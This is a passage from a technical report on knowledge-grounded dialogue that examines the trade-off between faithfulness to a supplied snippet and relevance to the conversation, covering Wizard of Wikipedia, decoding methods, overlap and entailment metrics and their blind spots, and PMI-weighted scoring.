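# Faithfulness and relevance in knowledge-grounded dialogue: the trade-off, and whether re-ranking avoids it

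## The task, and what makes a reply faithful or relevant

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is the task of writing the next turn of a conversation based on a supplied piece of text. For example, a program chatting with someone about surfing might be given a sentence on surfing from an encyclopaedia. Its reply should be based on that sentence and also answer what the person has just said. Researchers took up the task because neural chatbots, which hold their knowledge in their weights, write fluently but get facts wrong. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a transcript in which the language model GPT-3 wrongly describes the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho as a former Go champion. When a text is supplied, the model can draw its facts from it, and other people can check the reply against it.

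In symbols, the input consists of a dialogue history x (the turns so far, including the person's last message) and a knowledge snippet k (the text that the reply should rest on). The output is a reply y. A language model assigns each possible reply a probability, which it builds up token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

p(y | x, k) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, k)

The model conditions on both x and k at every step, but nothing in the formula forces it to make good use of either. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, add the two requirements that define success: the reply must be coherent with the history, and some non-empty part of the knowledge must support it. In this report, relevance means meeting the first requirement and faithfulness means meeting the second. Real systems also have to find k, a problem that Shuster and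 colleagues study. Many experiments skip this search and give the model a sentence that a person has already picked.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset used in most of these experiments. In each conversation, one crowdworker, the apprentice, plays a curious learner and chats freely with another, the wizard. Before each turn, a search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, about 61 sentences in all, and shows them only to the wizard. The wizard clicks on the sentence most useful for the reply, or on an option for using none (6.2 percent of the time), and then types the reply. Wizards had instructions to write a relevant and engaging reply from the text rather than parrot it. For a model trained on the data, the selected sentence is k and the wizard's reply is the gold reply, the human answer that researchers use as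 a reference.

The collection has 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics from commuting to Gouda cheese. Half of the test set covers topics that also occur in training, and the other half covers 58 topics that do not. Apprentices ask a question in only 13.9 percent of their training utterances. They make remarks much more often, so the wizard usually has to continue the conversation, and there is seldom a single right answer to compare the reply with.

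The gold replies are poor examples of faithfulness. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists classify 200 of them. Of these, 19.7 percent were entirely hallucinated, meaning that the snippet did not support their content, and 42.3 percent were partly hallucinated. Another 24.1 percent were faithful and fitted the conversation, 8.5 percent were faithful but did not fit it, and 5.3 percent were too vague to contain any claim. The much larger audit in *FaithDial*, by Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), found that 20.9 percent of the wizards' replies were faithful. People who chat about a topic bring in their own experiences and opinions, even when they have just selected a sentence to draw on.

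### Faithfulness and truth

In *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues formally define a reply as faithful if some non-empty part of the knowledge entails it, so that the reply must be true if that part is true. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the reply is actually true, so a true statement can be a hallucination. In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model summarizing an article on vaccines, which might add that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. They class this addition as a "factual hallucination" because it is correct but appears nowhere in the article. Conversely, a reply that repeats a mistake in the snippet is faithful.

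Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn the idea into a test for ordinary readers, who put "According to" and the source in front of a statement and judge whether the result is right. They leave the trustworthiness of the source to a separate assessment. Their main example also shows that judging faithfulness can require the conversation history as well as the reply and the snippet. A user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The history is needed to identify who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to. With that information, a snippet that gives Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the answer after some arithmetic.

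The definition is hard to apply to conversation, because much of what people say asserts nothing about the topic. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri and colleagues put replies such as "I don't know about that" in a separate generic class, because admitting ignorance does less harm than making something up. *FaithDial* goes further. In one of its dialogues, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs, and the snippet only defines surfing. The original wizard claimed to love it. In the corrected reply, the wizard says that a bot cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks and then gives the definition of surfing. The snippet does not entail that the speaker is a bot, so the working standard is looser than the formal one. A system may be polite and honest about itself, provided that what it tells the person about the topic comes from the snippet.

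### Relevance and topic

Relevance is how well a reply answers and continues the dialogue history. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, put it to human raters as follows: "Is this response a natural reply to the previous utterance in the conversation?" For faithfulness they asked whether the document supports all parts of the response, and told raters to disregard relevance while answering. Raters marked each quality from 1 to 5. (Cheaper automatic measures of faithfulness include Knowledge F1, which counts words shared with the snippet, and entailment scores from a trained classifier.)

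A relevant reply must do more than stay on topic, as one conversation from the same paper shows. One speaker mentions riding a unicycle. The other says this is amazing, and that they have no sense of balance and struggle even with a bike. According to the snippet, people have lately used unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking or trials. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied with sympathy but no information. A second version, trained with control codes (extra input tokens that steer the model towards text close to the evidence), repeated the snippet without its first three words. That reply is about unicycles but does not respond to what the person said. Two invented replies cover the remaining cases.

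| | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Even a bike is hard? Then this may amaze you more: people now take unicycles on rides much like mountain biking." (invented) | "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials" (GPT-2 with control codes) |
| **Not faithful** | "yeah i understand that. i'm glad i didn't have to worry about that" (GPT-2) | "Unicycles come in many colours." (invented) |

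GPT-2's sympathetic reply counts as unfaithful because it professes a personal feeling, which Dziri and colleagues class as hallucination in their study with the linguists. The remark about colours is true and on topic, but it is neither faithful nor relevant. Dziri and colleagues call the recited fact "uncooperative", after the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation.

Current benchmarks for large language models still have to guard against replies that are faithful but irrelevant. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests answers to requests about long documents, disqualifies a reply that fails to address the request, even if every claim in it has support. One such reply, to a user who wanted the main causes of an event, named none of the causes in the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts and updates only the models that act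 as judges.

### Extractive and abstractive replies

The recited unicycle fact is also extractive, because it reuses the snippet's wording. An abstractive reply restates the content in new words, as the invented reply in the top left-hand cell does. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) explains two measures from summarisation research that show how extractive a text is. Coverage is the percentage of a text's words that come from the source, and density is the average length of the copied stretches. The unicycle reply has a coverage of 100 percent and is a single copied stretch of thirteen words.

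Copying is the easy way to be faithful, but copying and faithfulness are distinct. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a person asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. The snippet credits the concept to Michael Boehm. GPT-2 answered "he did and it was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois", which copies eight words in a row and gets the answer wrong. "No, it was Michael Boehm" would have been right, but the snippet doesn't contain the "no". Rashkin and colleagues define the task as one where extraction alone isn't enough, since a suitable reply may need rephrasing or an inference.

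### From probabilities to replies

A trained model supplies only the probabilities p(yₜ | …). Decoding turns these into text, and the choice of decoding procedure determines how many different replies a system can choose from.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step until the reply ends. It is fast and deterministic, so the same x and k always give the same reply. However, it can miss the most probable reply overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A, so its reply has probability at most 0.18, while the best reply starting with B has probability 0.36. Getting several candidates from greedy decoding requires changing something else, such as the prompt or the model.

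Beam search keeps several partial replies at once. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token, scores the results by their total probability and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam size, which was 5 in the generative models of Dinan and colleagues. With a beam of 2, the search in the example above would have found the route through B. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, describe beam search as a generalisation of greedy decoding and list its known faults, including a bias towards short outputs when the beam is wide. It also gets stuck in loops in open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, show GPT-2 with a beam of 32 repeatedly generating the name of a Mexican university. The replies left in the beam at the end provide several candidates without extra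 computation, but they tend to share long openings, so there is little to choose between when all five are wordings of the same copied sentence.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Pure sampling often produces poor text because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together have enough probability that a bad one is eventually drawn. Two common methods exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens (k here is a count, not the snippet) and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. If the next-token probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.6 keeps two tokens and rescales them to about 0.71 and 0.29. If ten tokens have probability 0.1 each,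 the same threshold keeps six. Top-k would keep the same number in both cases, so it can include too many tokens when a few hold most of the probability or too few when many are plausible. Temperature is another setting, which divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding. Rashkin and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6 for their dialogue models.

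Sampling can produce more candidates just by running the model again, because each run makes a new random draw. Welleck and colleagues use "best-of-N" to mean drawing N complete texts and keeping the one with the best score. In dialogue, this amounts to candidate re-ranking.

### The frontier

Whether such a choice can improve both qualities depends on the available replies. Let F(y) and R(y) be the faithfulness and relevance of a reply y. One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on both qualities and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of replies that no other reply dominates. If a system returns a reply inside the frontier, it can switch to one that is better on one quality and no worse on the other, and often better on both. Once its reply is on the frontier, the system can improve one quality only by worsening the other.

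Suppose raters gave the recited unicycle fact 5 for faithfulness and 2 for relevance, GPT-2's sympathetic reply 1 and 4, and the remark about colours 1 and 1. If a system has only these three candidates, the recited fact and the sympathetic reply both lie on the frontier, and choosing between them means trading faithfulness against relevance. If we add the invented reply from the top left-hand cell, rated 5 and 5, it dominates the other three and the trade-off disappears. The frontier therefore depends on which replies are in the set. A re-ranker can do no better than the frontier of the candidates it is given, even if the model might have written better replies on another run.

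Published results are averages over many conversations, so a system can choose a reply on the frontier every time and still average lower on both faithfulness and relevance than it could have with the same candidates. Suppose one conversation has candidates scoring (5, 1) and (4, 4), and another has candidates scoring (1, 5) and (4, 4), where the first number is faithfulness and the second is relevance. A system that picks (5, 1) and then (1, 5) averages (3, 3), while choosing the (4, 4) reply both times would average (4, 4). The system weighed the two qualities differently in each conversation, and a more consistent rule could have raised both averages.

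Evidence from summarisation suggests that ordinary systems lie inside the frontier, meaning that they could be more faithful without copying more. Ladhak and colleagues sorted the training data for a headline-writing task into quarters by how much the human headlines copied from their sources, and trained one model on each quarter. They measured copying as coverage, and faithfulness as the share of annotators' judgements that called an output faithful. Faithfulness rose with copying, from 71.8 percent at 50.3 percent coverage to 89.2 percent at 86.9 percent coverage. These four models form a curve showing the faithfulness that copying alone can achieve. The standard model, trained on all the data, fell below that curve, since one of the four copied less (73.6 against 76.1 percent coverage) and was more faithful (86.7 against 83.3 percent).

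They then chose among the four models' outputs for each article. When human judgements guided the choice, the selected headlines reached 98.0 percent faithfulness at a coverage of 63.6. A trained selector reached 84.2 percent at a coverage of 64.6, which was better than the standard model on both measures but far less faithful than the human-guided selection. However, they studied the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness, and a headline doesn't have to respond to anyone. A reply can avoid copying its source and still fail to address what someone said, so the result shows that selection can beat a similar trade-off, but not whether it can do so for relevance in dialogue.

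## How the two qualities are scored, and how each score can be gamed

Placing a reply on the frontier requires one score for faithfulness and another for relevance. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so most experiments use a formula or a trained model instead. Errors in these scores matter more in candidate re-ranking than in ordinary evaluation. A researcher comparing two finished systems only needs a score that is right on average over many replies. A re-ranker returns the candidate with the highest score, so if some kind of bad reply scores too high, the person will get that kind of reply.

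One of the re-ranking mistakes listed in *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates many of the problems. The paper's re-ranker adds KF1 to a relevance score called FED. In the example, a person asks how old the footballer Thierry Henry is. The snippet contains his full name and date of birth (17 August 1977), and the information that he is a retired French professional who played as a forward and is second assistant manager of the Belgian national team. The re-ranker chose a near-copy of the snippet that left out his middle name and date of birth. Another candidate was "He was born on August 17, 1977". The snippet supports both replies, but only the second lets the person work out Henry's age.

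### Word overlap with the snippet

The simplest measures of faithfulness count words. Let s be the number of words that the reply shares with the snippet, and let |y| and |k| be the lengths of the reply and the snippet. Lexical precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the snippet, and lexical recall is the share of the snippet's words that occur in the reply. KF1 is their harmonic mean:

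lexical precision = s / |y|

lexical recall = s / |k|

KF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (|y| + |k|)

With articles and punctuation removed, the Henry snippet has 25 words. The near-copy has 20, all from the snippet, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its KF1 is 40/45, or 0.89. The reply with the date of birth has 7 words and shares 4 with the snippet (born, August, 17 and 1977), so its precision is 0.57, its recall is 0.16 and its KF1 is 8/32, or 0.25.

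Much of this gap is due to length. Even if all seven words of the short reply came from the snippet, its KF1 would be only 14/32, or 0.44. Adding another word from the snippet always raises KF1, whether or not the person wanted the information, and adding a word from anywhere else always lowers it. A reply therefore gets a perfect score by reciting the whole snippet and nothing else. Lexical precision doesn't reward length like this, since the one-word reply "1977" scores 1, but it also falls with every word of ordinary conversation.

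Both measures also fail to capture meaning. Rashkin and colleagues point out that leaving out the word "not" can reverse a claim while its lexical precision stays high. The third reply in the table below, an invented example, is false because it swaps the two countries in the snippet, but it still scores almost three times as high on KF1 as the correct answer.

| Reply | Does the snippet support it? | Does it answer the question? | Lexical precision | KF1 |
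|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy about his career | Yes | No | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "He was born on August 17, 1977" | Yes | Yes | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| "Thierry Henry is a retired Belgium forward and the second assistant manager of the French national team" (invented) | No | No | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gold reply: his date of birth, that he is 40, and a question about watching soccer | Partly | Yes | 0.22 | 0.19 |

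The gold reply, which is the friendliest and most direct answer, has the lowest scores of the four. (The snippet supports it only partly because working out that Henry is 40 requires knowing the date of the conversation.)

### Copied stretches

Coverage and density, the two measures of copying from summarisation research, can be computed for replies as well. The first step is to divide the reply into the longest stretches that also occur in the snippet. If |f| is the length of a stretch f, then

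coverage = (1 / |y|) × Σ |f|

density = (1 / |y|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is essentially the same as lexical precision. Density differs because it squares the length of each copied stretch, which gives long stretches much more weight than scattered words. The near-copy about Henry consists of stretches of 1, 1 and 18 words, so its density is (1 + 1 + 324) / 20, or 16.3. The reply with the date of birth has a density of only 0.57 because it puts the month before the day, so no two of its copied words are in the snippet's order.

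Dziri and colleagues used coverage and density to check that the corrected replies in *FaithDial* were not faithful merely through copying. Their annotators were told to paraphrase, and an automatic check stopped them from pasting segments of the snippet. The measures work well for that purpose, but they don't measure whether the snippet supports the reply. The false reply about Henry has a coverage of 1 and a density of 2.3, which looks like a moderately free use of the source.

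Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, score the creative use of knowledge as coverage divided by the square root of density. This correctly ranks the reply with the date of birth (0.76) above the near-copy (0.25). But the false reply gets 0.66, and the maximum of 1 goes to any reply made up entirely of snippet words with no two in their original sequence, such as a thoroughly scrambled snippet.

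### Entailment scores and FaithCritic

An entailment score comes from a classifier instead of a word count. The classifier takes the snippet as a premise and the reply as a hypothesis. It outputs probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the first of these:

entailment score = p(entailment | k, y)

Rashkin and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, and combined all labels other than entailment into a single class. The classifier labelled 23 percent of the human replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia training data as entailed. That is close to the 20.9 percent that the *FaithDial* audit found to be faithful, so the classifier seems roughly right in aggregate.

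In principle, such a classifier can accept a paraphrase and reject the reply with the countries swapped. But its input doesn't include the dialogue history, and "No, it was Michael Boehm" follows from the snippet about the George Foreman grill only if you know the question. Good replies also contain things no premise could imply, such as the question about soccer at the end of the gold reply. Dziri and colleagues found that about a third of the faithful replies in *FaithDial* include a follow-up question. And because every sentence implies itself, copying is again the safest way to get a high score.

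Rashkin and colleagues' results suggest that selecting replies by these scores can raise a score while lowering human ratings of faithfulness. They trained the language model T5 with control codes and then added resampling, in which the system draws up to ten replies until one has high lexical precision, avoids the first person and passes the entailment classifier. Resampling raised the share of replies that the classifier accepted from 89.0 to 94.0 percent, but human ratings of faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42 out of 5, a statistically significant difference. This is one small comparison, with only 100 rated replies per system.

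FaithCritic is an entailment classifier built for dialogue. Dziri and colleagues trained it on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, using the original replies as examples of hallucination and the corrected replies from *FaithDial* as examples of faithfulness. Because the annotators had to paraphrase, many of the faithful examples share few long phrases with their snippets, so the classifier is less likely to learn to equate copying with faithfulness. On BEGIN, a benchmark of replies with human labels, its F1 score was 12.8 points higher than that of classifiers trained on earlier dialogue data. But it may have learned a different shortcut. In the original replies, the wizards often talk about their own tastes and experiences, while the corrected replies are written in the voice of a bot, so a classifier could tell many of the pairs apart by tone without comparing them with the snippet.

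A FaithCritic score is also hard to interpret as an absolute number. Yang and colleagues applied it to replies from Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, alongside HalluJudge, a large language model trained to detect hallucinations. With greedy decoding, the average FaithCritic score was 28.5 out of 100, while HalluJudge accepted 86.9 percent of the same replies. The two metrics ranked decoding methods in mostly the same order, and both put top-k sampling last. But FaithCritic gave Llama 2 a higher score than the similarly sized Mistral (28.5 against 21.8), while HalluJudge gave Mistral the higher score (89.8 against 86.9). Both metrics are safer for comparing ways of decoding one model than for comparing different models or estimating how often a system hallucinates.

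### Scores for relevance

Relevance is harder to compute because there is no single text to compare the reply with. One approach is to ask how probable the reply is as the next turn of the conversation, according to a model trained on dialogue. A common choice is DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on discussions from Reddit. The score is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

L(y | x) = (1 / |y|) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

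This score penalises replies that don't follow from the conversation, but it also penalises informative ones. A bland reply such as "I'm not sure" fits after almost any question and consists of common words. A specific answer contains names and numbers that the model has little chance of predicting, especially as the snippet is not part of its input. In a ten-token reply, a single token with probability 0.001 is enough to halve the geometric average probability. A re-ranker that used only this score would tend to choose fluent, safe replies that contain little information.

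FED also uses DialoGPT but looks one turn further ahead. It measures how likely the model considers various follow-up remarks that its designers wrote by hand, some approving and some complaining:

FED(x, y) = Σ log p(approving remark | x, y) − Σ log p(complaining remark | x, y)

If a reply makes no sense, a remark like "I'm confused" should be more likely to follow it. Different sets of remarks give scores for 18 qualities, including fluency, specificity and relevance, and none of them requires a gold reply. But the score measures how people on the internet tend to react, and many of them let an irrelevant answer pass without comment or approve of a cheerful reply with no content. Here too, the input doesn't include the snippet, so an interesting invention can score as well as an interesting fact. Wilie and colleagues chose FED because of its reported agreement with human judgement, but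 they suspect that errors like the one about Henry's age occur because automatic metrics agree only weakly with people.

Embedding similarity is cheaper. An encoder converts the dialogue history and the reply into vectors, e(x) and e(y), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

Texts on the same subject have similar vectors, so this score measures topic more than relevance. A reply about unicycles will score well in a conversation about unicycles even if it ignores what the person said. Repeating the person's own words is the surest way to get a high score. In an example from Wilie and colleagues, someone says they have heard that the singer Axl Rose was known for throwing tantrums, and GPT-2 replies "He was known for throwing tantrums". The reply adds nothing, but it will score very high because the two sentences are so similar.

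Differences between systems on this measure also tend to be small. Yang and colleagues, who use it to score coherence, tested eleven decoding methods with Llama 2 on *FaithDial*, and ten of them scored between 55.4 and 57.6 out of 100. With greedy decoding, switching to another dataset changed the score by more than seven points. When a paper reports that a method improved faithfulness and left embedding similarity unchanged, relevance may have held steady, or the measure may be too coarse to detect a loss.

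### Overlap with the gold reply

Many papers compare each reply with the gold reply, using the same F1 formula as KF1 (with the gold reply in place of the snippet) or BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU-4 is based on pₙ, the share of the reply's n-word sequences that also occur in the gold reply, for n from 1 to 4:

BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the gold reply.

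This kind of comparison gives a sensible result in the Henry example, where the near-copy shares no words with the gold reply and has an F1 of 0, while the reply with the date of birth scores 0.56. But "Forty, going by his birthday" would also score 0, although it answers the question. A version of the gold reply that wrongly gave his birth year as 1987 and his age as 30 would score 0.89, because it would share 16 of its 18 words with the original.

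The reference reply itself may also be bad. In another of Wilie and colleagues' examples, someone asks what happens in bowling if you don't hit any pins, and the reference reply says you make a strike. The snippet does not support this, and it is the opposite of the truth. When Wilie and colleagues had people rate reference replies from 1 to 4, the averages were 2.64 for faithfulness and 2.09 for relevance, so a system that matched such replies exactly would not be very good at either.

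Overlap with the gold reply also mixes the two qualities. The wizards took some of their words from the snippet (Rashkin and colleagues found that, on average, 43 percent of the words in a training reply also occur there), so a system can often raise its overlap by copying the snippet. Relevance can also stay almost the same while BLEU changes a great deal. In Rashkin and colleagues' tests, the original Wizard of Wikipedia model had a BLEU-4 of 1.5 and a later system, dodecaDialogue, had 10.0, but human raters gave them 4.61 and 4.73 out of 5 for relevance. Plain T5 received the highest relevance rating, 4.84, with a BLEU-4 of 7.6.

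### Agreement with human ratings

Rashkin and colleagues also compared their measures of faithfulness with human ratings of individual replies. They took 100 replies from each of six systems and had three people rate each reply. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Measure | Correlation with rated faithfulness | Correlation with rated relevance |
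|---|---|---|
| Lexical precision | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Lexical recall | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Entailment (RoBERTa) | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| No first-person pronouns | 0.53 | −0.03 |

Crude word counting did better than the entailment classifier, and none of the measures indicated relevance. Rashkin and colleagues conclude that the measures are useful for faithfulness but need to be read alongside other scores.

The correlation of 0.05 with relevance is poor evidence that selecting for word overlap does relevance no harm. Relevance ratings hardly varied, with all six systems averaging between 4.61 and 4.84, and no measure can correlate strongly with ratings that barely change. Faithfulness ratings did vary, but much of that variation was between systems, whose averages ranged from 2.48 to 4.64. A measure can therefore correlate highly with faithfulness by distinguishing weak systems from strong ones. These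 correlations do not test the harder task a re-ranker faces, which is to distinguish between several replies from the same system to the same person.

In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that earlier comparisons with human ratings used only a few hundred examples, and that a metric can correlate highly with those ratings by measuring something that merely tends to accompany faithfulness. If most of the faithful replies in a sample are near-copies, a measure of copying will look like a measure of faithfulness.

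Dziri and colleagues built BEGIN, a set of 12,288 replies from four dialogue systems, each trained separately on three datasets. Three annotators classified each reply as fully attributable to the knowledge snippet, not attributable, or generic, and the majority label was used. Of the replies, 23.5 percent were fully attributable, 70.1 percent were not attributable, and 6.4 percent were generic. Dziri and colleagues then tested eight automatic metrics against these labels. Some count shared words, and others compare embeddings or use entailment classifiers. One, called Q², generates a question from the reply, looks for the answer in the snippet, and checks whether that answer agrees with the reply.

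All of the metrics fell short. They tended to misjudge faithful replies that were highly abstractive and unfaithful replies that borrowed many words from the snippet, and they did even worse when the source text was long. The Henry table contains both kinds of error, with the correct date of birth scoring low and the swapped countries scoring high. This matters for the trade-off because a faithful reply in new words is the kind most likely to satisfy both requirements. A re-ranker that uses such a metric may have a reply like that among its candidates and still return one copied from the snippet.

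### Replies that say too little

Besides copying, a system can game a faithfulness score by avoiding claims. Bal and Puhan (2026) came across an extreme case in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with passages from each of five search methods, and once with no passages. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 using the evaluation program DeepEval. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with passages, depending on the search method, and 0.978 without them, the highest score in the study.

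Bal and Puhan explain this as an artefact. DeepEval lowers the faithfulness score when an answer contradicts the supplied text, and without passages there is no text to contradict. Faithfulness in dialogue requires the text to support the answer, so by that standard any of these answers that made a claim would have failed. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to say it had insufficient evidence if the documents lacked enough information, and that reply contradicts nothing. The problem was visible in the score for answering the question, which was 0.287 without passages and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them.

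The disqualification rule in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* guards against this kind of evasion. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and uses three large language models as judges. Each judge marks a reply inaccurate if any claim that needs support has none in the document or the request. A reply also counts as inaccurate if all three judges decide that it does not adequately address the request. The final score is the percentage of accurate replies, averaged over the judges.

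The rule lowered the scores of the nine models in the original comparison by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8 to 82.9. It dropped from first place to second, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The gap between these two models is within the margin of error both before and after the change. OpenAI's o1-preview lost the least, falling from 62.1 to 61.7.

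These small changes probably understate how often replies missed the point, because a reply stays in if even one judge finds it adequate. The judges were also right only 67 to 70 percent of the time on a test set of 450 replies with known labels. Their error rates imply that two thirds of those replies had the same label, so always giving that label would have been right 67 percent of the time.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Of the fifteen models it tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest grounding score, at 74.2 percent. The paper reports only the scores after disqualification, so the effect of the rule on these newer models is unknown. In both versions the rule sets only a minimum for relevance, so a grounded reply that barely addresses the request earns the same credit as one that answers it fully.

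## Why keeping to the knowledge can cost relevance

A knowledge-grounded reply depends on both a knowledge snippet and the conversation, and a system that follows the snippet more closely often follows the conversation less. One reason is the way a model combines the two inputs. The snippet may also be a poor fit for the conversation, and the supported replies in the training data are mostly plain statements of fact. If those replies cause the loss of relevance, better data should reduce it, and *FaithDial* tests this.

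### Two inputs for one reply

The history x and the snippet k both affect the probability of a reply y. To separate their effects, multiply and divide that probability by p(y | x), the probability of the same reply without the snippet:

p(y | x, k) = p(y | x) × [p(y | x, k) / p(y | x)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x, k) = log p(y | x) + PMI(y; k | x)

PMI(y; k | x) = log [p(y | x, k) / p(y | x)]

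The second term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the reply and the snippet, given the history. It is positive if the snippet makes the reply more probable, negative if the snippet makes it less probable, and zero if the snippet makes no difference.

The first term is a rough measure of relevance, with the same bias towards bland replies as the DialoGPT score. The second is a rough measure of faithfulness. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use it to measure faithfulness in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. They computed it with a small open language model and tested it on BEGIN, the benchmark of human-labelled replies. Its F1 score for detecting fully attributable replies was 0.697, against 0.610 for Q² and 0.573 for FaithCritic. When they left the history out of the formula, the score fell to 0.643.

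In an ordinary model both terms count equally. A system that should be more faithful can give the second term a larger weight w:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + w × PMI(y; k | x)

When w = 0, the snippet has no influence, and when w = 1, the model is the ordinary one. The table applies three weights to replies from the unicycle conversation, using invented probabilities and base-10 logarithms.

| Reply | log p(y \| x) | PMI | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 1.5 |
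|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy without information | −8 | −1 | −8.5 | −9 | −9.5 |
| Answers the person and uses the fact | −14 | 6 | −11 | −8 | −5 |
| Recited fact | −20 | 11 | −14.5 | −9 | −3.5 |

The ordinary model gives the highest score to the reply that answers the person and uses the fact. With half the weight on PMI, the sympathetic reply scores highest, until w passes 1.2 and the reply that recites the fact overtakes it.

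This happens because poor fit largely cancels out of the PMI. A reply that ignores the person should be less probable both with and without the snippet, by roughly the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. Almost all of the penalty for ignoring the person is therefore in log p(y | x), which matters less as w grows. PMI also adds up over tokens, so a reply that reproduces more of the snippet tends to have a higher PMI. But the loss isn't inevitable, because if the middle reply in the table also had the highest PMI, it would beat the recited fact however large w became.

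Decoding methods that apply such a weight token by token run into this problem. Nandwani and colleagues found that the extra weight sometimes makes the model pick words from the document that break the grammar, so they allow only tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Yang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding, which amplifies the snippet's effect, on Llama 2. Compared with greedy decoding, it raised the share of replies that HalluJudge accepted from 86.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered coherence from 57.3 to 52.8, by far the largest drop among the methods they tried.

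### Hiding part of the input

The balance between the inputs can also shift without any change to the model or the decoding. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) trained T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia in the usual way. They then had it write replies for the validation set with varying shares of the words deleted from either the history or the snippet. They scored faithfulness (their "attribution") with an entailment classifier, and relevance (their "specificity") with DialoGPT's log-probability for the reply.

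Deleting words from the snippet made replies less faithful but more relevant, and deleting words from the history did the reverse. The losses are unsurprising, since a model can't use words it doesn't receive. The gains are better evidence that the two inputs compete, because if the history only helped the model choose how to present the snippet, hiding it would not bring replies closer to the snippet.

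However, the classifier may account for part of the gain in faithfulness, because it tends to reject replies that make sense only alongside the question, and a model that isn't given the question will write fewer of those. Similarly, DialoGPT tends to favour bland replies, which could explain some of the gain in relevance when the snippet is missing.

Chawla and colleagues' results for human replies are another reason for caution. They rescaled both scores so that copying the snippet word for word gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for relevance, while DialoGPT's reply, written without the snippet, gets 0 for faithfulness and 1 for relevance. On the test set, the human wizards' replies scored 0.189 for faithfulness and 0.297 for relevance. Plain T5, which was trained on wizards' replies, scored higher on both, with 0.639 and 0.385. The wizards' lower faithfulness score is plausible because they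 often add things of their own, but their lower relevance score is much less plausible. The masking experiment therefore shows that the two scores trade off in this model, but it can't show how much of the change a person would notice.

### When the snippet does not suit the conversation

Sometimes the snippet offers no good answer to the last message. Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, tested whether other people would find the wizards' chosen snippets suitable. They took one turn from each of 798 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and showed ten annotators about 30 snippets for each turn. Annotators marked every snippet that someone could use to write a relevant next reply. The threshold for counting a snippet as suitable was 60 percent of annotators.

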